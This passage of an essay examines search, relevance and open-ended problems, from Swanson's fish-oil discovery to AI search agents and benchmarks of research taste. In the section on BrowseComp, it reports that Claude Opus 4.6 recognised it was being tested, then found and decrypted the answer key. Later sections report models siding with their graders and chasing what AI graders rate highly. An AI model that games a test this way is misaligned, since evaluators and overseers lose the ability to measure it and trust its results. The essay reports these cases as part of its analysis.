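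By the second meeting, the students had decided against 60 of the 86 references they had first called at least partly relevant, and had obtained only 15. Some of this was for practical reasons, since all the students had trouble getting documents. The final round is also hard to interpret because by then most students were thinking about the whole thesis, not just the proposal.

Other studies found more stability. In a 1994 study described by Saracevic, Smithson followed 22 graduate students writing a report on a set topic. Of the documents the students considered relevant at the start, they still considered 82% relevant at the end, although they cited only 12% of them. In 1998, Bateman asked 35 students to rate the importance of 40 criteria at six stages of a research paper, and the ratings changed little. Smithson's students probably made steadier judgments because their topic was set,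 while the students preparing proposals were still deciding what to study.

In 2006, the information scientist Gary Marchionini called searching to learn or investigate "exploratory search", as distinct from looking something up. Someone who looks up a phone number can compare the result with the request, but someone investigating a subject has to compare, interpret and combine sources, and may come away mainly with a better question. Marchionini noted that investigators tend to need high recall, while web engines focus on putting a few good results on the first page.

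A search engine can still help with every query in an exploratory search, because each one reflects some need, even if that need lasts only ten minutes. But the standard of relevance changes between queries, and in all of these studies the person changed it.

### Recognising what you did not know to look for

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they came across it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma: people can't search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

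Ordinary search avoids the dilemma because people can know something about what they are looking for without knowing the thing itself. The householder could start a search by describing the drip, as Belkin's group recommended, and would know a repair had worked if the drip stopped.

Plato's own example has the same structure. Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The original has an area of four square feet, so the new one must have eight.

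- The boy first suggests sides of four feet, but this gives an area of 16.
- He then suggests three feet, which gives nine.
- Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square. A square built on that line has an area of eight.

Socrates concludes that the boy's soul is remembering what it learned before birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy had a way to test answers from the beginning. He couldn't have named the right length, 2√2 feet, but he could check each suggestion by working out the square's area.

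The dilemma is worse for someone who has neither a useful description nor a quick test. A doctor researching Raynaud's syndrome in 1985 could have read an article about fish oil and blood without seeing any reason to keep it. The article didn't mention Raynaud's, and nobody had suggested that fish oil might treat it.

### How Swanson found the link

Don Swanson published the suggestion in 1986. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes his general method using three letters, where C is the problem, A is a possible remedy, and B is something that connects them. When the remedy is unknown at the start, the method works roughly like this:

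1. Search for articles on C, here Raynaud's syndrome, and list what they report about it. Patients tended to have unusually viscous blood, and their platelets (the cells that help blood to clot) clumped together too readily.
2. Choose one of these features as B and search for it separately, without mentioning Raynaud's.
3. Look for something that changes B in the right direction. Fish oil contains a fatty acid that makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump.
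4. Check whether anyone has already connected A with C.
5. Read the two sets of articles together, to see whether the reasoning holds up, and propose the link as a hypothesis.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson did much of this by hand, comparing article titles. His argument rested on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's, and the two groups did not cite each other. The groups were relevant only together, as Cooper's definition allows.

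The method produces far more chains than anyone could investigate. If the articles on a disease mention 50 features, and the literature connects each feature with 200 substances, there are 10,000 chains. Many will be worthless, because medical articles share so many words.

Swanson and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do part of the work. It lists the terms shared by the titles in two sets of articles, but people have to narrow the list. Swanson and Smalheiser compiled several thousand words for the program to ignore. A user can also limit the results to a category such as dietary factors or toxins, which rules out most of the possible answers before an expert reviews the remaining terms.

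Even a convincing chain is only a reason to test the hypothesis. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College ran a trial and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long their fingers could be exposed to cold before blood flow stopped. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks.

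Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, clearly benefited. The researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 such patients who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson cited the trial as support for his claim that unconnected literatures can contain new knowledge. The trial was small and its result mixed, but it does support the fish oil hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that medicine needed Swanson's method to find the link, because DiGiacomo's team may have had the idea independently. They explained that they had tried fish oil because its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, among other effects. Research on the treatment also stayed limited. *The efficacy of complementary and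 alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids, the group that includes those in fish oil.

Swanson understood each step of the chain, so he could see that fish oil was promising, but he couldn't tell whether it worked because there was no evidence yet. His case is therefore only a partial failure of the second condition. Someone who didn't know why viscous blood mattered would not have reached the hypothesis.

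### Systems that propose hypotheses

Later programs have automated more of Swanson's method, and the field is now called literature-based discovery. Bekhuis describes a system by Marc Weeber and colleagues that converts the words in abstracts to standard medical concepts, so that different names for the same thing match. With its help, they identified four diseases that the drug thalidomide might treat, including chronic hepatitis C. *EpiphaNet*, a tool from 2010, finds associations from the contexts in which words appear and lets scientists explore them.

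More recent work includes *BioVerge* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that propose biomedical hypotheses and evaluate their own proposals, and *GIANTS* (2026), which is about using language models to anticipate scientific insights from existing literature.

Such systems are difficult to evaluate. Bekhuis reports that developers usually checked whether a program could rediscover the links that Swanson had found, since few other hypotheses of this kind had been clinically tested. This rewards programs for imitating Swanson. She suggested giving a program only the literature up to a certain date and counting how many later discoveries it predicted. That is a better test, but it would count a correct hypothesis as a mistake if nobody had followed it up.

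Waiting for the results doesn't avoid this, because somebody first has to find a hypothesis interesting enough to pay for testing it. A search engine gets thousands of clicks on a page about taps at almost no cost, while judging a single medical hypothesis may take a clinical trial.

### Problems that occur only once

Some problems provide hardly any feedback. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called such problems "wicked", meaning hard to pin down rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" ones. Their examples included street crime, poverty and the route of a freeway.

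Rittel and Webber argued that the information needed to understand a wicked problem depends on one's idea for solving it. For example, city planners who want to reduce traffic jams by widening a road need traffic counts and construction costs. If they think people drive because they can't afford to live near their work, they need data on rents. The planners need at least a rough solution in mind to know which information is relevant, so they can't collect it all first and choose a solution afterwards.

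Rittel and Webber also argued that wicked problems have no stopping rule and no final test. Planners stop when they run out of time or money, and a freeway goes on affecting a city for decades. Planners also can't learn by trial and error, because they can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily remove it. A search engine can show each of two rankings to half of its users and keep the better one, but planners can't try two plans on the same city at once.

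Rittel and Webber argued that every wicked problem is essentially unique, because one difference may outweigh any number of similarities. Planners can learn from other cities, and a search engine will find them many reports, but a subway that suits San Francisco may not suit a city that resembles it in most respects.

This overstates the difference between wicked problems and ordinary ones. No two dripping taps are exactly alike either, but the differences rarely affect the repair. Planners also have evidence from many places on some questions, such as whether wider roads attract more traffic. The third condition is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many similar cases there are, how soon their outcomes are known, and whether they are similar in the ways that matter.

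Losing feedback does the least harm to methods that used little of it. An engine that matches words can find a good report on freeways no matter how unusual the city is, but it cannot detect whether reading the report led to a better decision.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, took a more optimistic view the same year in an article on ill-structured problems. He described a well-structured problem as having, among other things, a definite test for solutions and a fixed set of possibilities to search. An architect designing a house starts with neither, but divides the work into parts, such as the floor plan and the heating, and each part is fairly well structured by the time the architect gets to it. The client's reactions to early drawings also add requirements nobody had mentioned at the start.

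Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and thought that programs could handle both with much the same methods. His account works only if the architect remembers the right considerations at the right moment, such as the need for a chimney before the roof is finished. He treated this as recognition, in which something in the current drawing brings the relevant knowledge to mind. This plausibly describes what experts do, but Fodor would have asked how the right knowledge comes to mind so often. The architect also still relies on the client to decide what is worth having in a house.

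### Hard searches with fixed criteria

A search can be very difficult without being open-ended. In a systematic review, medical researchers try to find every study that bears on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. They first write a protocol stating which patients, treatments and outcomes a study must cover to be included. A database search might then return 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 meet the criteria. Lawyers have a similar task when they must hand over every document that fits an opponent's request.

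Software can now do much of this work once people have fixed the criteria. In the technology-assisted review that Cormack and Grossman studied, the process is as follows:

1. A reviewer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A program learns from the marks and ranks the remaining documents.
3. The reviewer judges the highest-ranked ones, and the program learns from these judgments too.
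4. The cycle continues until few new relevant documents appear.
5. The reviewer checks a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones are left.

In 2011, Grossman and Cormack compared this kind of review with people reading every document, using five requests from TREC's 2009 legal track. The averages were:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-assisted review | 77% | 85% |
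| People reading everything | 59% | 32% |

In the technology-assisted reviews, people read about 2% of the documents on average. The comparison used two of the most successful teams, one of them Cormack's own, so it shows what was possible, not what a typical law firm would achieve. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's test had to guess which words the documents used, whereas in technology-assisted review the program learns which words matter from the documents that reviewers mark.

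In medicine, researchers often measure the benefit as work saved over sampling:

> work saved = share of documents left unread − (1 − recall)

Suppose a reviewer with 10,000 abstracts stops after reading 4,000 and has found 95 of the 100 relevant ones. The reviewer has left 60% unread, and recall is 95%, so the work saved is 0.60 − 0.05 = 55%. The formula subtracts 5% because someone reading in random order could also skip 5% of the abstracts and expect to find 95 relevant ones.

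Aaron Cohen and colleagues introduced this measure in 2006 and tested a classifier on 15 reviews of drugs. The classifier reduced the reading for 11 of the reviews, and for three of those it reduced the reading by at least half. In 2015, Alison O'Mara-Eves and colleagues surveyed the research and concluded that software might reduce the work by 30% to 70%, though it would sometimes miss 5% of the relevant studies.

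The first two conditions hold in these reviews, because the protocol or the legal request exists beforehand and a trained reader can apply it. The third doesn't require thousands of searchers, because one reviewer can provide the feedback by judging thousands of documents. A unique lawsuit can supply all the feedback the program needs, provided the reviewer's idea of relevance stays the same. If the lawyers change their theory of the case halfway through, a program trained on the earlier judgments will find documents that fit the old theory rather than the new one.

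Writing the protocol is the open-ended part of a systematic review. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a review of blood-pressure drugs should count only strokes and deaths or also tiredness, and they can't get the answer from a list of 10,000 abstracts.

### Unsolved problems with a settled test

Mathematicians call a problem open if nobody has solved it, but most open problems in mathematics are not open-ended. The statement of the problem fixes what would count as a solution, even if nobody knows how to find one. Rittel and Webber gave solving an equation as an example of a tame problem.

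*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. In November of that year, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

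A checker of this kind meets the second condition better than a human reader could. It also gives feedback on each formal attempt, so a system can find out that a step fails and try another argument. Even if the problem is unique and famously hard, the criterion for success stays fixed. Left to Solve, a website where people can set their own AI agents to work on open problems, has the rule "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts". The site lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 already have a statement in Lean.

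People still have to check that the formal statement says what the mathematicians meant. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Leech and colleagues treat checking the statement as a separate task from checking the proof.

Finding a proof also involves judging relevance, which is often very difficult. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes an example from the mathematician Roman Sauer. He has a favourite technique for replacing a manifold, which is a space that looks flat close up, with a different kind of object from another branch of mathematics, and had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. The technique and the paper appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly be further apart.

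This is much closer to what Fodor wanted explained than a search engine finding a page about taps. The model picked out, from all of mathematics, a technique that was relevant in two unexpected places. This is good evidence that a machine can find distant connections when there is a firm test of whether they help, but it doesn't show how well a machine would do without the test. The systems involved also do far more than return documents, so the result can't simply be counted as evidence about search engines.

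Some of mathematics is open-ended too, including deciding which problems are worth solving and which definitions are worth having. People have done most of this so far. Many of AI's early successes in mathematics were on questions posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a possible counterexample. It ranks problems by combining language models' judgements about which problem in a pair is more important. The models may well agree with mathematicians about most pairs, but they were given criteria for importance, including how central a problem is to its field, how widely a solution would matter and how famous the problem is. A model can use these criteria to recognise a problem that mathematicians already care about. A new kind of question that nobody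 values yet would score badly for fame and perhaps for centrality, even if mathematicians later considered it the most important on the list.

### Short searches with a person in charge

A defender of step 4 can reply that open-ended work consists largely of short searches, each of which can meet the three conditions well enough. Swanson looked up Raynaud's syndrome, then blood viscosity, then fish oil. Each time, he had a need, could recognise a useful article and was using an ordinary index. Simon's architect similarly breaks one ill-structured problem into many smaller, better-structured ones.

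Bates anticipated part of this reply. She denied that berrypicking is just a series of "mini-matches", because searchers also change their techniques and sources, and often come across information without typing a query. That was a good objection to the databases of 1989, which offered few of the techniques she listed. It is weaker now that software can follow citations and list an author's other works as easily as it matches words. She wanted systems to provide all these techniques, but she expected the searcher to choose among them.

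The reply is right about the individual searches. It leaves out how one search leads to the next, and in Swanson's case he made several different kinds of choice:

- He chose a condition that was worth treating.
- He decided that blood viscosity was worth pursuing separately from the disease.
- He recognised fish oil as something patients could reasonably take.
- He judged when the chain was strong enough to stop searching and publish.

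Only some of these choices seem to require a person. Picking viscosity out of a list of features takes medical knowledge, but a program could rank the features by how often they lead to treatments. Whether painful fingers are worth treating depends on the people who have them. Deciding when to stop involves both kinds of choice, because it depends on how likely another search is to find something and how much the result would matter. The lawyer makes a similar decision about how far to read down a ranked list.

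The same is true of the boy in *Meno*. He could check every step for himself, but Socrates chose the problem, asked the questions and drew the diagonal. To know how good the boy was at geometry, we would have to see what he did without Socrates.

An experiment could estimate how much the person contributes to open-ended searching. Researchers could give many people, including some experts, the same engine and the same vague problem, then have a separate panel rate their work months later. They could also give some participants a fixed list of follow-up queries instead of letting them choose their own. If the results depended mostly on who chose the queries, most of the competence would lie in choosing them. The panel would need a standard for its ratings, but its members might reasonably disagree about that standard if the problem were truly open-ended.

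Until someone measures this, the reply supports only a weaker version of step 4, that a goal-free tool can be very useful to a person working on an open-ended problem. Step 5 is the claim that the tool itself can be competent at such a problem. To defend step 5, someone would have to show that a tool can make a good share of the choices a person makes between one search and the next, including what to look for.

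## Search agents that choose their own intermediate questions

Swanson decided what to look up after each search, and so did the householder who went from worn washers to water softeners. A search agent is a language-model system that issues its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. An agent that did this well would do much of the work that a search engine leaves to a person.

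### One request from start to finish

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program around it to act as an agent. When the model writes a query in an agreed format, the program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues writing. Tallinn had expected someone to wrap a tool in a "master" program of roughly this kind.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes research proposals. At each step, the agent plans, searches, marks a paper to keep, revises its draft, condenses its history into notes, or submits. It has a limited number of steps and can cite only papers it has retrieved.

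Suppose the householder gives an agent their address and asks, "Would a water softener stop my taps wearing out, and is it worth the money?" The work might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Main source of the standard of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | splits the request into questions about water hardness, limescale, prices and running costs | training data, which show what people consider before such a purchase |
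| Search | looks up the hardness of the local water | the system, which wrote this question |
| Select | keeps the water company's figures and drops a page by a softener seller | the developer, whose scoring rewarded reliable sources |
| Revise | finds that the water is soft, drops the question about prices and looks up what else wears out valve seats | the user, who wants the taps to last |
| Stop | ends the search when new pages repeat earlier ones | the developer, who set the budget and the rewards |
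| Report | advises against the softener and suggests checking for grit in the pipes | the user's question, and the developer's rubric for a good answer |

Revising the plan is the step least like an ordinary search. A page comparing water softener prices was relevant when the agent made its plan, but stopped being relevant once the agent learned that the water was already soft, although the householder had said nothing new. That change followed from the householder's aim and the softness of the water, and the agent only had to combine the two.

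Deciding when to stop also combines facts with someone's preferences. Let p be the chance that another search would correct a wrong recommendation, g the amount the correction would save, and c the cost of searching. Another search is worthwhile when:

> p × g > c

If a water softener costs $1,500 and there is a 1% chance that one more search would prevent a pointless purchase, the search is worth $15, far more than it costs to run. The agent can estimate that chance from what it has read, but the value of preventing the purchase depends on how much the money matters to the householder.

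An agent doesn't have to calculate this explicitly, because training can give it habits that approximate the rule. In *Search-R1* (2025), Bowen Jin and colleagues trained a model to search, using a reward that depended only on whether its final answer was correct. Nobody judged the intermediate queries, so the model had no human relevance judgments of them to reuse. It had learned to write from human text, and people had supplied the correct answers, but it discovered by trial and error which queries helped.

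### Questions with one hidden answer

OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for search agents, in April 2025. The question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question whose short answer would be hard to find but easy to check. One sample question asks for a conference paper whose first author went to Dartmouth College as an undergraduate and whose fourth author went to the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone can check a suggested paper in minutes, but checking every paper at the conference would take thousands of searches.

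People who tried questions written by others gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. When the benchmark launched, GPT-4o with web access answered about 2% correctly, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent about half. By early 2026, developers were reporting scores above 80%.

BrowseComp tests hard searches, not open-ended problems, because each question fixes the need in advance and has an answer that the agent can recognise. But the agent chooses every query. When Swanson was searching, choosing queries seemed to need a person, and on these questions agents now do it better than most people can in two hours.

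Agents also do well when the answer is not on the web. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems with checkable answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write programs, answered 98% correctly at an average cost of under $3 each.

A correct final answer doesn't show how the agent got it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that on two BrowseComp questions, after a long and fruitless search, Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking a test, identified which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. Someone who needed the answer might be quite happy with this, since the answer key was extremely relevant to the question. Using the key was a problem only for people who wanted to measure how well the model could search.

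### Reports and vague requests

Most requests for research don't have a single correct answer. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Manasi Sharma and colleagues had experts write more than 2,500 criteria for judging reports on a range of realistic requests. The leading agents of the time, from Google and OpenAI, satisfied fewer than 68% of the criteria on average. Most of their failures came from missing context the request only implied or from reasoning badly about what they found. Much better agents have come out since.

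A rubric replaces the user's standard with an expert's, which the expert has to write before seeing the report. For the question about the softener, an expert might award points for comparing three models, estimating the cost of salt and mentioning the extra sodium in softened water. If an agent found that the water was already soft and stopped there, its report would score badly even though it would be the most useful.

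People who assign their own work can recognise such a report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Sometimes the agent can't find out what matters without asking the householder. Suppose the water is hard after all, and a $1,500 softener would save $250 a year in repairs and heating. The softener would pay for itself in six years. A householder who stays for 15 years would gain $2,250, but one who moves out after two and leaves it behind would lose $1,000. The agent can't look up how long the householder plans to stay, and the answer could change its recommendation, which makes this a good clarifying question to ask.

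*InteractComp* (2025), by Mingyi Deng and colleagues, tests whether agents notice such gaps. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure in terms that also fit something better known, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for the details that distinguish the two. The best of 17 models answered 14% correctly, compared with 72% when the question included the missing details. Scores rose sharply when the researchers forced the models to ask, so the models could use the answers but hadn't recognised that they needed them.

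Newer models may be better at this. According to its developer, OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before making consequential decisions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

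Mowshowitz was reporting his own and other users' impressions, not a controlled test. But his complaint fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that an OpenAI model increasingly sided with its grader during training. We might also expect what he describes if developers train agents mainly on problems with known answers, which give a model plenty of practice at searching but little at finding out what someone needs.

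### Choosing experiments and choosing proposals

Researchers have to choose their own questions, often without knowing whether the answers will be worth having. The ability to choose well is called research taste. Two 2026 tests of research taste in models produced very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model then chose the next one. The model could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

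Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

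The models were still worse at some things. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the models' submissions for components that were new to the literature, and it found none in these or in the experts' submissions.

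*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs. In each pair, a researcher who felt confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

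Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the rest scored about 50%. Even 60% is only narrowly better than guessing, because random guesses on 92 pairs can easily score ten points above or below 50%. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting, and scored 48% at low effort.

The contrast appears even within a single model. Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* tasks but did no better than chance on *TASTE*.

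### Whether a fixed measure explains the difference

Each *TasteVal* task comes with a score to improve, while nobody can score a safety proposal so easily. Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much this matters by hiding the score on four tasks. The models were told only that a hidden score existed, and they lost access to the data and program that had let them track their progress. Their efficiency compared with the experts fell by about half:

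| Model | With the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score. If the drops are real, seeing the score helps a lot. But Opus 5 without the score was still about half as efficient as the best experts, so removing the score doesn't seem to reduce a model to guessing.

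*TASTE* technically has a fixed measure too. According to Anthropic's post about the work, the test's main metric is agreement with people, but the models can't consult it as they go. In *TasteVal*, a model that chooses a bad experiment sees a poor result and can try something else, while in *TASTE* it gets one choice and no feedback. The important difference may therefore be feedback during the work rather than the existence of a measure.

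There is some evidence that models have some ability to predict the results of experiments, at least when those results are numerical. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Recent models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score would equal the last one and the lowest error that random variation would allow.

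Another possibility is that people disagree too much for a model to learn what they want. Before the safety researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In another 17%, someone had misread the proposal. More facts or a second reading could settle many of these disagreements, but not those about what is valuable. Still, people reached 77% on the pairs in the final test, so those pairs did reflect some shared preferences that models could learn.

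The models also focused on how well each proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had been given when writing it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the failure comes from a tendency to follow prompts too closely.

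*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judgment in a way that depends less on what people value. It pairs 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' scores for soundness, meaning whether the method can work. Zhong and colleagues cite it as showing that models rate unsound ideas as sound. A model doesn't need to care about a result to notice that a method can't produce it, so a lack of concerns doesn't obviously explain this failure.

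### Good designs for less interesting questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separately tested how well AI models choose research questions and how well they design studies. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder and asked them to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

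Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, nearly all the leading models' designs beat his, partly because the models had started looking for natural experiments, in which events happen to split similar people or places into groups that a researcher can compare. But graders still mostly thought his questions were better.

The models had no score to guide them while they wrote either part, so a visible measure can't explain why they did better at design. More likely, they did better because researchers have written a great deal about what makes a design convincing and largely agree about it, but have no similar agreement about which questions matter. The human graders in this study did not consistently agree about which questions matter, and Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful target at all.

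The comparison also put the models' questions at a disadvantage. Hall and Myers chose highly cited papers, so other researchers had already found Snyder's questions worth pursuing, but no one had selected the models' questions in this way.

*IdeaTaste* seems to show the opposite pattern. Zhong and colleagues gave agents using six models the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, then compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals resembled the 2026 papers about 26% as closely as those papers resembled one another in the works they cited, and 18% as closely in their ideas. The agents matched the human papers much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach or the research plan.

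This is less of a contradiction than it looks. Papers that share a problem rarely share a detailed plan, so a good plan may have no match. The six models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whereas Hall and Myers's best results came from the most capable models. And the measure rewards agents for doing what the field did, which may differ from what was worth doing.

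Zhong and colleagues anticipated that last problem. They had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews. Most of these ideas were apparently weak, not opportunities the field had missed. The experts could still have undervalued an unfamiliar idea, as readers in 1985 might have with an article about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

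### A borrowed need or a provisional goal

When the agent looks up the hardness of the water, it chooses an action for the effect on the agent's own information, which a ranking program never does. The implications for step 5 depend on how we describe the agent's intermediate questions.

One description is that the agent still serves the user's need. It asks about water hardness only because the householder asked about the taps, so if the householder writes, "Never mind, I'm moving out," it should drop that question along with the rest. Even when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the models made their own test data, Opus 5 often chose data to match its guess about the hidden test, so the measure it made up was an estimate of someone else's.

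On the other description, the agent now has provisional goals. It adopts them during the work and may drop them an hour later, but until then they determine what it looks for and what it ignores. The householder never wanted to know about grit in pipes. If the agent wrongly decides that grit is the cause, it may run its next 50 searches on filters, and each may find exactly what the agent was looking for without helping the householder. The search model doesn't account for this kind of mistake, because it takes the need as given and measures only whether the results meet it.

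These descriptions are compatible, since a goal can be both borrowed and real. A defender of step 5 would have to give up the strict definition of a goal-free tool and allow goals that the system derives from a request and drops when the request ends. That change seems reasonable, but it weakens the claim and raises the question of whose request the agent is serving. An agent that writes a report to please a grader has also borrowed its standard, but from the developer rather than the householder.

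Researchers could test where a search agent's goals come from by changing the user's need halfway through a task, without changing how the grader scores the result, and seeing which intermediate questions the agent drops. If it dropped questions that no longer helped the user, that would be good evidence that the need guiding its search came from the user. If it kept questions that still earned points, its goals would depend more on the grader.

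Neither result would show where a worthwhile request comes from. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give AI systems research tasks measured by an easily checked number, but that human researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and why. *TasteVal* does not test this decision, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, because its models were given their problems. Hall and Myers came closer, since their models had to find their own question, but people had chosen the field and the models had first read examples of questions that one person found worth asking.
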